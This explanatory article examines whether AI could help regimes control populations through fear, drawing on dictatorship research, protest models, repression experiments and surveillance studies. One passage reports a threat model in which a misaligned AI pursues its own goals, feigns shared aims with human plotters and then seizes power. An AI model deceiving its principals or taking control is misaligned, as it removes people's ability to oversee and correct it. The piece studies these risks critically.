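# Could AI be used to control populations through fear? Arguments and evidence

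## What is control through fear, and when would it be a catastrophe?

In its strongest form, the claim that AI could keep whole populations obedient through fear is that a ruler with sufficiently capable AI could read everyone's messages, work out who is disloyal before they act, and send machines to punish them. Obedient machines would carry out the cruel orders that human soldiers and police sometimes refuse. People would come to expect punishment for any dissent, with no hope of a sympathiser inside the regime, so they would stay quiet. The ruler might then need very little violence.

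Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a leading AI company, makes a version of this argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He had already warned of catastrophic risks from AI for years, as Fortune (2026) noted. He imagines AI that could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so, and enough armed drones to follow every citizen. This AI would be far more powerful than the systems of early 2026, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei's first remedy is to stop selling advanced chips to China, where several of Anthropic's rivals work. But he also counts AI companies among the possible tyrants.

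People worried about control through fear long before AI. In George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), the state can watch Party members through screens in their homes, and they never know when someone is looking. Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who had fled Nazi Germany, argued in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) that terror was the essence of Hitler's and Stalin's rule, and that it grew as real opposition disappeared. As the internet spread, scholars began to write about "digital authoritarianism", meaning the use of information technology to watch, repress and manipulate people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) extends this work to AI and draws on Arendt to explain how regimes strip chosen groups of legal protection. Writers on AI risk also fear that such a regime could spread across the world or never end. Amodei describes one such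 future, modelled on the world of Orwell's novel, in which several autocracies with powerful AI cannot conquer each other but each is secure against its own people.

### Fear, spin and dependence

Control through fear means keeping people obedient by making them expect punishment, whether or not it would come. Because obedience depends mostly on that expectation, rulers of this kind publicize their punishments. General Franco of Spain had a special sentence, *garrote y prensa* (strangulation with press coverage), for prisoners whose fate he wanted widely known. In *Informational Autocrats* (2019), the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who give this example, attribute such cruelty partly to weak policing. A state that rarely catches disloyal acts has to make the punishment horrific to compensate for the low chance of suffering it. The deterrent is roughly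 the chance of detection times the severity of the penalty, so a state that catches one dissenter in a hundred needs a terrible punishment, while one that catches nine in ten can make do with a lost job or a refused passport. This is one reason surveillance matters so much in the argument about AI.

Control through spin means keeping people content by distorting what they know, so that they think the ruler is competent. *How Modern Dictators Survive* (Guriev and Treisman, 2015) models this mathematically. Citizens in the model cannot directly see whether the ruler is competent, so they judge from their living standards, state propaganda, and whatever a better-informed elite manages to tell them. If enough of them decide the ruler is incompetent, they revolt. The ruler can spend money on propaganda, censorship, buying off the elite, or police, but this spending makes citizens poorer, which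 they take as evidence of incompetence. Rulers in the model use force on the general public only as a last resort, because people see it as a sign that everything else has failed. This result holds only if force is not too cost-effective, and one fear about AI is that it would make force cheaper.

Control through dependence keeps people obedient because they need something the controller can withdraw, such as income, services, information or companionship. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's long-time leader, recalled ending a sit-in by communist students this way: he sealed off the schools, shut off the water and electricity, told the parents that dysentery was going to spread, and waited. Guriev and Treisman note that rulers who avoid open repression also take away jobs, housing, education and travel documents, partly because they can pass these losses off as non-political. Lee's warning to the parents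 was also meant to frighten them, and most rulers mix their methods like this.

### Who would be in control

The obvious controller is a state, and it need not be a dictatorship. Sania and colleagues studied six AI systems that authorities run in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found similar enabling features in democracies and autocracies, including police access to centralised administrative data and human oversight that fails because users do not follow the rules. Six cases, chosen only from systems with enough public documentation in English, cannot show how common these features are.

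Control by a small group is the less familiar possibility. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, considers what would happen if AI systems loyal to one person could do all that work instead. It argues that a handful of people could seize even an established democracy and then replace their own supporters with machines. The researchers worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI projects. Their argument assumes AI that beats the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking, well beyond what existed when they wrote. In a later essay, Amodei reached a related conclusion, that neither governments nor companies can safely hold such AI without checks.

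An AI system could also end up as the controller. Researchers call an AI misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend. With enough power, such an AI might seek people's obedience to further those goals, or at least try to keep people out of its way. The Forethought researchers say plotters might seize power using AI that only pretends to share their aims, then lose that power to the AI. In a forum post on the report *AI-enabled coups*, they say that a takeover by AI and a coup by people using AI would follow much the same steps.

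### The tools, and what AI does

All of these controllers would rely on some mix of surveillance, propaganda, censorship and force. Surveillance reveals what people do and think, propaganda spreads a chosen message, censorship blocks other messages, and force makes threats credible. A ruler can use the same tool for different purposes. Informers, for example, can identify people to arrest or report what the public would like to hear.

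These tools have usually needed a lot of labour or money. Guriev and Treisman cite a report that China employed two million people to police the internet. In Peru, Alberto Fujimori's government paid the main television channels more than $36 million a year to slant their coverage. Sania and colleagues argue that AI extends the reach of these existing practices, lowers their cost and makes it harder to hold anyone responsible.

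Three kinds of system come up most often. The first is the language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text, rather than from hand-written rules, to produce more text. It does this well enough to answer questions, summarise documents and hold a conversation. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, the work of more than 100 experts, explains that training adjusts the strength of the connections in a large network of simple processing units until the output improves. Developers then refine the model with further examples and with rewards for good answers. Language models appeal to censors because they can sort messages by meaning, while a keyword filter only matches words.

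An AI agent combines such a model with software that lets it plan and act, for instance by searching the web or running programs, with little human supervision. Facial recognition, which British police run live from vans, turns a picture of a face into a string of numbers and compares it with the numbers for faces on file. The system reports a match if the two are close enough, and the operator decides how close that is. A looser setting produces more false positives, harmless people flagged as threats, while a stricter one produces more false negatives, real opponents the system fails to flag.

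### From fear to spin, and back again in Russia

Rule by fear is less common than it was, according to the best-known account, Guriev and Treisman's *Spin Dictators* (2022). They contrast fear dictators, who repress openly and want people to know it, with spin dictators, who hold elections they make sure to win and hide any violence they commit. Khalilzada's review of the book gives the thresholds. A fear dictatorship allows no criticism in the media, commits ten or more political killings a year and holds at least 1,000 political prisoners in a year. A spin dictatorship stays below both numbers, lets at least one opposition party run and leaves a few critical outlets alone. The rest are hybrids. In a RevDem interview, *Democracy Depends on Those Who Are Harder to Fool*, Treisman said that in 2015 more than 40 percent of non-democratic leaders were spin dictators and fewer than 20 percent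 were pure fear dictators. He and Guriev attribute the change mainly to education and open economies, which make crude repression less worthwhile for rulers.

Their starkest evidence concerns mass killings, meaning sustained violence in which agents of the state intentionally kill at least 1,000 noncombatants from a particular group. In the earlier paper, Guriev and Treisman reported that 22 percent of non-democracies were carrying out such killings in 1975 and 6 percent in 2012. The size of the drop is uncertain, because in 2019 they used the same definition but reported a peak of 33 percent in 1992 and a fall to 12 percent by 2013. Both sets of figures show a large decline by the 2010s, but if the later figures are right, the share peaked after the Cold War and did not fall steadily from the 1970s.

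Other measures show the same decline. Using more than 950 sources, the two researchers estimated political killings and prisoners under leaders who first took power after 1945 and lasted at least five years in a non-democracy. Of those who started in the 1980s, 62 percent had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28 percent of those who started in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59 percent for the 1970s group to 16 percent for the 2000s group. Human rights groups report abuses more fully than they used to, which ought to make recent dictators look worse, so the true decline may be larger. But these figures count each ruler equally, regardless of population, so China has the same weight as Singapore. China has more than a billion people, and Treisman classes it under Xi Jinping as a fear dictatorship that uses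 high-tech tools to make intimidation more effective.

The book treated Vladimir Putin as a leading spin dictator, while noting a drift towards force, and it appeared weeks after he invaded Ukraine in February 2022. By then his government had closed the remaining independent media and threatened people with 15 years in jail for calling the war a war. David Patrikarakos, who praised the book in The Spectator Australia, called the invasion the "one problem with their thesis". The political scientist Kathryn Stoner argues in *The Putin Myth* (2023) that spin has limited effect once real competence declines. Russian real incomes shrank between 2009 and 2022, and the government relied increasingly on fear from 2012, so the war sped up a change that had begun ten years earlier. *Trading Iron Fists for Instagram*, in Diplomatic Courier, makes the separate criticism that some rulers with a modern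 image, including Paul Kagame of Rwanda, never gave up murder.

Guriev and Treisman concede part of this. Treisman told RevDem that Russia had moved from spin to fear between 2018 and 2022, and called such reversals desperate measures and a sign of weakness. In Democracy Paradox's *Sergei Guriev Revisits Spin Dictators*, Guriev dated the final switch to about a week into the war in Ukraine, when Putin saw the protests and the independent media's growing audience. He also admitted that too few spin dictatorships have ended for anyone to know what usually follows them. In Meduza's *Putin's 'fear dictatorship'* (2023), a year after the invasion, Treisman said he still saw some spin in Putin's rule.

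The labels are applied more loosely than the thresholds suggest. When Treisman called Russia a fear dictatorship in 2022, he counted fewer than 100 political prisoners, excluding people jailed for religious reasons. The book's threshold is 1,000. Stoner mentions a rumoured 14,000 arrests of protesters in the weeks after the invasion, so the classification depends a good deal on whether one counts arrests or long sentences. By either count, a government that had relied on spin for years turned quickly to open fear once spin stopped working.

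### When control becomes a catastrophe

Whether control through fear is a catastrophe depends on how many people live under it, how badly it harms them, how long it lasts, and whether anyone can undo it. A clear case would be a regime that rules millions of people, takes away their lives, their liberty or any safe way to object, lasts a generation or more, and cannot be ended by ordinary means such as an election, a revolt or the ruler's death. Where to draw the line is partly a matter of judgment, and a regime that falls short on one measure can still qualify if it is extreme enough on another. The height of Stalin's Great Terror lasted less than two years, but his police shot hundreds of thousands of people, and nobody could undo that. The most extreme case is what some writers call stable totalitarianism, a regime of total control that lasts for centuries or longer because the usual causes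 of collapse no longer exist.

Cuba offers a smaller case. Fidel Castro jailed some dissidents for more than ten years. His brother and successor, Raúl, held them for just a few days, which Guriev and Treisman describe as enough to intimidate without attracting attention. These detentions seriously wrong the people held and may well frighten their friends, but they affect a small number of activists, who are free to start again afterwards if they dare. If every Cuban faced the same few days in a cell for any critical remark, every such remark was detected, and this went on for fifty years with no prospect of a change of government, it would be a catastrophe even though the penalty was no harsher.

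## How does fear stop people from resisting?

A government that most people privately dislike can survive for decades if each of them expects to be alone in resisting it. Police can easily arrest one protester, but they would struggle to arrest a hundred thousand, and a crowd that size may bring the government down. So whether it makes sense for any one person to protest depends on how many others will turn out, and each of them is wondering the same thing. Social scientists call this a coordination problem.

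In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defines a person's threshold as the number of others who must already be acting before the benefits of joining them start to exceed the costs for that person. Someone furious or reckless may have a threshold of zero, while a cautious parent with a government job might wait until thousands of people are in the street. On this account, fear keeps people at home by raising their thresholds.

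### Ten people and a protest

Suppose ten people each have a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before they will join, and these thresholds run from 0 to 9. The person with a threshold of 0 protests alone, the person with a threshold of 1 then joins, and the chain continues until all ten are protesting. If everyone becomes slightly more afraid and each threshold rises by one, nobody will go first, so nobody protests. An outsider who saw no protest might well conclude that the group liked its government.

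Changing a single person's threshold can have almost the same effect. Granovetter imagined a hundred people with thresholds from 0 to 99, all of whom end up taking part. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first protester would stay alone. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) give the general rule in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. Everyone joins only if, for every number L from zero to one less than the group's size, more than L people have thresholds of L or lower. When all ten thresholds go up by one, the rule fails at L = 0 because no one has a threshold of zero. The average threshold matters much less. Ten people who each need one companion will never start, although their average threshold is 1, compared with 4.5 in the group where everyone marches.

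A ruler therefore does not need to frighten everyone. Jailing or intimidating the few people who would resist first can keep the rest from joining, which helps explain why Raúl Castro's short detentions of activists could be enough. Resistance can also fail to spread when people cannot see one another, because those who would join next may not know the people who already have.

Real people are less exact than this. Macy and Evtushenko ran simulations in which people sometimes acted too early or too late. They measured a person's threshold T and the current turnout L as percentages of the group, and set the chance of taking part in each round at 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))), where a smaller m makes people more erratic. With m at 0.2, someone who wants to see 10 percent of the group protesting first will still protest alone in about 12 percent of rounds, and someone who wants to see 50 percent will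 do so about once in 22,000 rounds. In groups where strict thresholds would have kept everyone at home, a little randomness could start a protest that spread. Chance mattered more in larger groups, so a ruler of millions cannot count on nobody ever going first, although the simulations did not include the risk of prison for protesting early.

Threshold models also depend on people being more willing to protest when others do, but some would rather let others take the risk. LeBas and Young (2023), in *Repression and Dissent in Moments of Uncertainty*, cite an experiment in Hong Kong in which potential dissidents became more likely to act when they learned that a protest would be smaller than they had expected, though their own evidence from Zimbabwe suggests the opposite.

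### Hidden opinions and surprise revolutions

People who stay at home waiting for others to act may also applaud the leader, hang up his portrait and tell pollsters they are content. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a view you do not hold because expressing your real one could endanger or disadvantage you.

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, turned the idea into a model. Each person has a private view x, from 0 for complete agreement with the government to 1 for complete agreement with the opposition, and must publicly back one side or the other. Backing a side brings rewards, such as jobs, friends or freedom from harassment, that grow with that side's share of public support. It also costs people some self-respect if they do not mean it. If S is the share of support they expect the opposition to have, they side with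 the opposition when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

Here F and f are the rewards for backing the opposition and the government, and N is the satisfaction of being honest. As S rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so each person has a tipping point, which is lower for people who dislike the government more. The formula doesn't include the benefit of a better government because one person's support hardly affects who rules. N helps explain why some of the Shah of Iran's supporters stayed loyal, at great risk, even after he had fallen. People who cared only about rewards would have changed sides once the rewards for backing the opposition were greater.

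A government may look secure just before it collapses, because everyone can see public support but nobody can see the tipping points. As evidence, Kuran cites well-informed people who had every reason to predict revolutions correctly but failed to see them coming. In Switzerland in early 1917, Lenin predicted that his generation would be dead before revolution came to Russia. Three days before the monarchy fell, the British ambassador reported "some disorders" but "nothing serious". In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure, but he left Iran 16 months later. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that it would succeed. As late as December 1978, his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

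Kuran made the same argument about Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991). He wrote that East Europeans, by hiding their dislike of communist rule, misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could work. After a revolution, people speak freely about grievances they had concealed, and historians can easily make the revolution look inevitable.

The theory is hard to test because hidden tipping points can explain both a revolution and its absence. But it gives a good reason to distrust calm as evidence of consent. It may also explain why revolutionary governments so often turn on people who risked their lives for the revolution. Kuran suggests that the new leaders remember how quickly the last regime lost its support and fear that any opposition they tolerate will become unstoppable.

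### How fear could change the decision

Neither model explains how fear affects someone's judgement. Aldama, Sambrano and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Test of the Effects of Fear in a Coordination Game*, distinguish the possible effects using a game in which two citizens each decide whether to mobilise against a regime that falls only if both do. Staying at home is worth −c, where c is the harm of living under the regime. Mobilising brings a loss of θ (theta), which stands for injury or worse, and a gain of R if the other citizen mobilises too. It is therefore worth R − θ to each citizen if both mobilise, but −θ to a citizen who mobilises alone.

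Neither citizen knows θ. Each receives a private signal equal to the true θ plus a random error, much as real people judge the danger from the news and from what they have seen the police do. Each can also use the signal to guess what the other will do, because someone who has heard alarming news can expect that the other has probably heard something similar.

The best strategy for both is a cutoff rule: mobilise if the signal is below some value k, and stay at home if it is above. A citizen whose signal is exactly k is indifferent, which means that

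R × (chance that the other mobilises) − (expected θ) = −c.

In the experiment the average θ was 1, and the signal was as reliable as this prior information, so a citizen's expected cost was halfway between 1 and their signal. With R at 1 and c at 0.5, the cutoff signal is 1. A citizen who receives it expects a cost of 1 and thinks the other citizen is equally likely to mobilise or stay at home. Mobilising is therefore worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, the same as staying at home.

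Fear could tip this balance in three ways:

- **Pessimism about costs.** A frightened citizen may read the signal as worse than it is. Taking a signal of 1 for 1.4 raises the expected cost to 1.2, and mobilising is then worth −0.7 even if nothing else changes.
- **Pessimism about others.** If the citizen thinks the other has only a 40 percent chance of mobilising, the value falls to −0.6. This can happen even when both of them judge the danger correctly.
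- **Risk aversion.** A frightened citizen may prefer the certain loss of staying at home to a gamble. In the researchers' example, greater risk aversion lowers the cutoff only from 1 to 0.98 when the stakes are lowest, but to 0.72 when they are highest.

### Fear in Zimbabwe and in the laboratory

The best evidence that fear itself suppresses dissent comes from Zimbabwe. In *The Psychology of State Repression*, Young (2018) randomly assigned 671 opposition supporters to either an exercise that made them mildly afraid or a neutral one. The frightened group dissented much less, both in hypothetical situations and in their actual behavior. They were also more pessimistic about the risks and less willing to take them, as the game would predict. Because the assignment was random, the fear exercise very likely caused the difference.

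Aldama, Young and colleagues tested the two-citizen game and found no such effect overall. They ran 32 sessions with 432 people, mostly undergraduates, at two American universities. Participants in some sessions watched a clip from a horror film and heard sudden loud noises during play, while those in the others watched a film about the solar system. Everyone played 15 rounds. In five, the opponent was a computer that always played the best strategy, so pessimism about other people could not affect play. In another five, players knew the true cost, θ, so they could not be pessimistic about it. Fear made no detectable difference overall in any kind of round. The one exception was that frightened players mobilised more when they knew the true cost and the stakes were high.

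The players seem to have understood the game, since they mobilised less when their signals were worse. The film also seems to have frightened them, by about half a point on a four-point scale, although a stress-related enzyme in their saliva did not clearly rise. The researchers think the setting is the most likely explanation. Students were choosing between "Action A" and "Action B" for about $16, and their fear came from a film unrelated to the choice. But unrelated fear did change political behaviour in Young's experiment, which the researchers cite, so the film's irrelevance cannot fully explain the result. The stakes seem a better explanation, since the Zimbabwean opposition supporters in Young's experiment had real violence to think about. The study could also have missed a modest effect, because everyone in a session watched the same film, so it effectively compared 32 groups.

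### When repression backfires

Real repression does more than frighten people. LeBas and Young surveyed 928 mostly urban Zimbabweans in 2018, then called between 219 and 242 of them in each of five rounds from July to November. The presidential election at the end of July followed an unusually open campaign. Two days after the vote, soldiers fired on protesters and bystanders in the capital, killing seven, and weeks of arrests, beatings and abductions followed. The share of respondents who reported intimidation in their own community rose from 23 percent just before the election to 38 percent just after it.

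LeBas and Young compared changes in the protest intentions of people who had just seen or heard about local repression with changes among people who had not. Among opposition supporters and people with no party, exposure raised the stated likelihood of protesting by 0.54 points on a four-point scale. This is backlash, in which repression increases opposition. People who had encountered neither protest nor repression averaged 0.75, so an increase of that size would move the average person from just below "a little bit likely" to just above it. Those exposed to repression knew that protest had become more dangerous, but they were also somewhat angrier and felt about five points warmer towards the opposition on a 100-point scale. LeBas and Young conclude that anger and loyalty seem to have outweighed the greater risk.

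The effect was no longer detectable by the next interview, two to four weeks later. The study measured intentions rather than actions, because asking people whether they had protested might have put them in danger. People who see repression may also differ in other ways from those who do not, although the two groups' intentions had not been diverging beforehand. With those cautions, the result is compatible with Young's experiment, because the exercise in that experiment targeted fear, whereas soldiers who shoot at a crowd cause both fear and anger.

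Other research on repression is just as divided. LeBas and Young describe theories and studies in which repression deters people by raising the risks or making success look hopeless, and others in which it deepens grievances, provokes outrage or makes people feel a moral duty to their group. Both could be right if resistance follows an upside-down U, rising under moderate repression and falling when repression is extreme. LeBas and Young found no sign of this pattern, but the beatings, arrests and threats they studied were mild by historical standards. They do not expect their findings to hold for totalitarian regimes or mass killing, the cases most relevant to a catastrophe.

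Repression in Zimbabwe has both strengthened and weakened resistance. In the early 2000s, attacks on the opposition strengthened its activists' commitment and made it hard for others to stay neutral. In 2008, violence peaked before a presidential run-off, and the opposition withdrew. The government also survived the backlash of 2018 and went on repressing its critics.

Timing probably matters as well. LeBas and Young expect people to react most strongly when they are unsure how strong the government is, for example around an election, a change of leader or an economic crisis. When the government is plainly in control, people already believe that protest will bring punishment and achieve nothing, so more violence changes little. A ruler who could prevent such uncertainty should therefore face less backlash.

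### Why obedience must buy safety

Fear deters people only if obeying is safer than resisting. Suppose protesters face a 50 percent chance of prison and everyone else a 1 percent chance. Staying at home then greatly reduces the risk of prison. But if the police arrest so many harmless people that everyone else faces a 45 percent chance, staying at home barely reduces the risk, which is one reason errors matter so much for control by AI. Aldama and colleagues make obeying safer in their game by assuming that the regime can see at least some of what each person does and punish accordingly.

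The game also suggests that people mobilise more often when life gets worse for those who obey. If c rises from 0.5 to 1 and nothing else changes, the cutoff moves from 1 to more than 2. A citizen who would have mobilised half the time now does so more than 80 percent of the time.

Even very arbitrary terror can deter resistance, because resisting can still be much more dangerous than obeying. Stalin's police killed many people who had obeyed, yet no general uprising followed. Most people who kept quiet survived, while open revolt would have meant almost certain death. Terror also makes people afraid to find out who agrees with them.

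Anger can make people act despite that gap. In her doctoral thesis, *The Psychology of Repression and Dissent in Autocracy* (2016), Young describes an experiment in which a Zimbabwean opposition party sent either angry or enthusiastic campaign messages to mobile phone chat groups. The angry messages produced significantly more pro-opposition activity in the groups, and there was some evidence that they worked best in areas with a history of violence. Typing in a chat group is much safer than marching, so the experiment only suggests that anger could also bring people out to protest. Waging Nonviolence's *Movement success is less about overcoming fear and more about persevering through it* (2021) quotes a Tunisian, Ridha, on the violence of the Ben Ali regime, which fell in 2011: "Look how they are beating our mothers, how they are violating our homes." Ridha thought that even the French colonisers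 had not treated Tunisians this way. *Why Gen-Z Is Rising*, in the Journal of Democracy, likewise traces the Tunisian uprising to outrage at economic hardship, thuggish policing and officials who went unpunished.

Seeing other people dissent seems to have a longer-lasting effect than anger at repression. In LeBas and Young's study, when opposition and non-party respondents saw or heard about neighbours protesting, wearing opposition colours or speaking freely about politics, their protest intentions rose by 0.58 points. Repression raised them by about as much, but the effect of others' dissent was still present at the next interview. These respondents also expected more of their fellow citizens to dissent, as a threshold model would predict. They did not think repression any less likely, so other people's dissent seems to have encouraged them without making them feel safer. Images of dissent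 on social media had no clear effect.

People may also resist because they have little left to lose. An earlier model in *Fear and citizen coordination against dictatorship* (Aldama, Vásquez-Cortés and Young, 2019) allows for this. If fear makes life under the regime seem almost as bad as a failed protest, people have little more to lose by protesting, and the same risk aversion that usually keeps them at home can lead them to join. The frightened students who mobilised more when the stakes were high may be an example, though one exception among many null results is weak evidence. Young argues in the thesis that poverty may make coercion more effective, because poor people are more prone to fear and more physically vulnerable to violence, so the poorest people should not be expected to rebel first.

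Fear may also stop people from defending their ruler. Slantchev and Matush model a ruler who makes all political action, for or against the regime, more dangerous. Supporters are content with the status quo, so they have little reason to take the risk, while dissidents will lose unless they act. If dissidents challenge the regime, its supporters may stay at home. Something similar happened in Zimbabwe in 2018, where ruling-party supporters who saw local dissent felt warmer towards their party but were no more willing to wear its T-shirt.

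## How does being watched change behaviour, and what does AI change?

In the 1980s, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 85,000 regular staff and 142,000 unofficial informers in a country of roughly 17 million, so about one person in 75 worked for it in some way. The informers were ordinary people who kept their jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. Stasi officers chose them and generally turned volunteers away. The Stasi rarely had to force anyone to inform, as some informers believed in socialism and others wanted help with their careers.

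Much of the punishment was quiet. Students who seemed disloyal could lose the chance to go to university, and workers could lose a promotion or a job. The Stasi also ruined reputations by spreading stories that mixed truth with lies. Most people knew that there were informers but not who they were, so even asking a friend whether they would join a protest was risky.

Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, tested whether this suspicion outlasted the regime. On average, 0.38 percent of a county's population actively spied for the Stasi, ranging from 0.12 to 1.03 percent across counties. Comparing heavily and lightly watched counties could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers in places that were already unusual. The economists got around this by using the borders between Stasi districts. Almost everything else was decided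 centrally in East Berlin, but each district office chose how closely to watch its own territory, so neighbouring counties on either side of a border could be much alike and still have different numbers of informers.

The economists compared such pairs. To rule out local reasons for recruiting informers, they used only the part of each county's informer density they could predict from the rest of its district. They then followed East Germans in a survey that began in 1990, grouping them by where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell.

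An extra 14 informers per 10,000 people (one standard deviation) lowered a person's later income by about €84 a month. It also increased the share of time they spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points and made them 4.5 points less likely to intend to vote. Trust in strangers fell by a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move a person from the median to about the 46th percentile. Political interest fell more, to about the 40th. The loss of political interest was visible as soon as Germany reunified, while the loss of income appeared by the mid-1990s. Lichter and colleagues think mistrust led people to get less education, which reduced their earnings. The effects weakened somewhat in the 2000s and were smaller for people born from 1974 onwards, who spent only part of their childhood under the regime.

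These results depend heavily on the border comparison. Across East Germany as a whole, people in more heavily watched counties trusted strangers slightly more. The comparison seems sound, since the paired counties had similar industries and populations in the 1980s and similar voting and unemployment before the war. Allowing for political arrests barely changed the results, which suggests that the informers themselves caused much of the harm. But every part of East Germany was watched, so the economists could only compare places with more and fewer informers. They also measured trust after the dictatorship, not obedience during it. And the informer network, though enormous, did not prevent the regime's collapse in 1989.

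### How much do people hold back?

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or action because they think they are being watched. It is hard to measure because researchers have to estimate what people would otherwise have said or read. They got an unusual opportunity to study it in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting internet communications on a huge scale. The NSA had been doing this for years, so the disclosures made people more aware of the surveillance without changing how closely they were watched.

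Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted the monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, chosen from a US government list of terrorism-related keywords. Average views were 19.5 percent lower after the June 2013 disclosures than before. To separate a sudden drop from a gradual trend, Penney fitted one straight line to the monthly views before the disclosures and another to those after, then measured the gap between the lines. The gap was more than 30 percent of the previous month's views, or just under 25 percent without the article on Hamas, which drew huge numbers of readers during two wars in Gaza.

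Fear does not explain all of that fall. Views of English Wikipedia overall dropped by about 15 percent in the same month, which leaves roughly 10 percentage points for the chilling effect. Penney also thought the effect might be permanent, because views of the 47 remaining articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month and now began to fall by 26,000 a month. However, The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) pointed out that the study counted only desktop views at a time when readers were moving to phones, which could explain a slow decline but not a sudden one.

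The harshest criticism came from a statistician whom the US Justice Department hired after the foundation that runs Wikipedia sued the NSA. Salzberg (2019), in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, objected that Penney's model assumed a single break in June 2013 and would have found one even if readership had started falling earlier. Of the 48 articles, 35 had their busiest month before May 2013. That does not rule out a further drop in June, since an article can pass its peak and still lose readers to fear. Salzberg's stronger evidence is that views had also dipped in the summer of 2012, so part of the fall may have been seasonal, and that data up to November 2018 showed no long-term decline. Penney still calls the evidence "clear and compelling" in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*. A temporary drop of up to a tenth seems plausible, but the later data give little support to a permanent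 one.

Google searches also changed, but by less. Catherine Tucker and Alex Marthews asked people which search terms might get them into trouble with the government, then tracked searches for those terms through 2013. American searches for them fell by about 5 percent after the disclosures, according to Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*.

Experiments can separate the effect of surveillance from that of other events in the same month. Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, where the authorities had killed hundreds of people during protests less than two years earlier. Before the questions about politics, some respondents received a reminder that the government might be able to see what they did online. The reminder reduced answers to sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points. The drop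 was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 among everyone else. Other respondents received a promise of encryption, which had no detectable effect. Everyone in the survey already lived under surveillance, so the experiment measured only the effect of one more reminder, and the total effect of living in such a state could be much larger.

*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-week experiment with 827 internet users in Switzerland. The researchers prompted them 19 times and decided at random, each time, whether to show them an account of how governments or companies collect data. People felt less comfortable searching, sharing opinions and disclosing personal information when they had seen more of these accounts than usual. Those who saw more accounts in total were not reliably less comfortable than those who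 saw fewer. Because each prompt was random, most people probably saw similar totals, which would make such a difference hard to find. The experiment measured comfort, and people who feel uneasy may still behave as before.

Several other studies found little or no effect. Festic and colleagues describe an experiment in which teaching 500 Austrian students about data collection did not significantly change their behaviour. After Germany passed a law against online hate speech, a study of seven million Facebook comments found slightly more deletions for two months but no other sign of self-censorship. In Hong Kong, a survey before and after the national security law found no direct effect on what people said on Facebook. Opponents of the government were more afraid of the law, but they responded by protecting their privacy and became more politically active, much like the backlash in Zimbabwe.

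Most of these effects are small, and the clearest ones are short-lived. But most people in these studies had little reason to expect punishment for an ordinary search or comment. A government that reliably punished critics would probably change behaviour more, though no experiment could ethically test that. Even a small effect can matter if it silences the few people who would otherwise speak first.

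### Collecting, understanding and acting

Surveillance requires someone to collect data, a person or machine to work out what it means, and someone to act on it. Cameras and phones made collection easy well before modern AI, but interpretation remained slow. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, recalls that when Congress asked for evidence that the NSA's mass collection worked, the agency could point to only a single $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. London has cameras everywhere, but hardly anyone watches the recordings.

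AI mainly changes the middle stage. It can do four things that used to need a great many people:

- **Identifying faces and voices.** Voice recognition matches the sound of someone's speech to recordings on file, much as facial recognition matches faces. Both can attach a name to a recording that previously showed only a stranger. Both also make more chance matches as the list of names grows, and they struggle with poor light or background noise.
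- **Joining databases.** A phone number, email address or number plate that appears in two sets of records allows a computer to combine them. Someone who posts anonymously but once used the same account to get a discount from a shop may have revealed their name and address. Ordinary software can match identical numbers, while AI helps when names are misspelled or the only clues are a writing style and a few photographs.
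- **Reading and summarising messages.** Once software has turned speech into text, a language model can search it for criticism of the government, however the speaker phrases it. It can also list who agreed and summarise a year of conversations in a page. It will sometimes mistake a joke for a threat, or miss a code word that friends have agreed on.
- **Inferring opinions.** A program can learn which habits go with which political views by studying people whose views are known, then estimate the views of people who have said nothing. It might use what they read, whom they call and where they go.

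The last of these is the most frightening and probably the least reliable. Many people in a dictatorship hide their real views, so a program trained on what the government believes about them may learn to recognise people who act loyal, including those who secretly hate the regime. Informers and secret recordings could supply more accurate examples, but not for everyone. Even a program that wrongly flagged only one loyal person in a hundred would flag about a million in a country of 100 million.

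These abilities would be more powerful combined than used alone. Ball imagines a US administration preparing for protests against immigration raids. AI-run accounts spend months building a believable history, then join the protesters' private chat groups. Other programs match usernames to real identities, and facial recognition alerts the police when particular people cross a line. Ball argues that all the necessary technology already exists, and that only policy and budgets prevent this from happening. The individual pieces do exist, but the scenario is invented and assumes that they would work together with few errors. The next section examines actual deployments, which are a better test.

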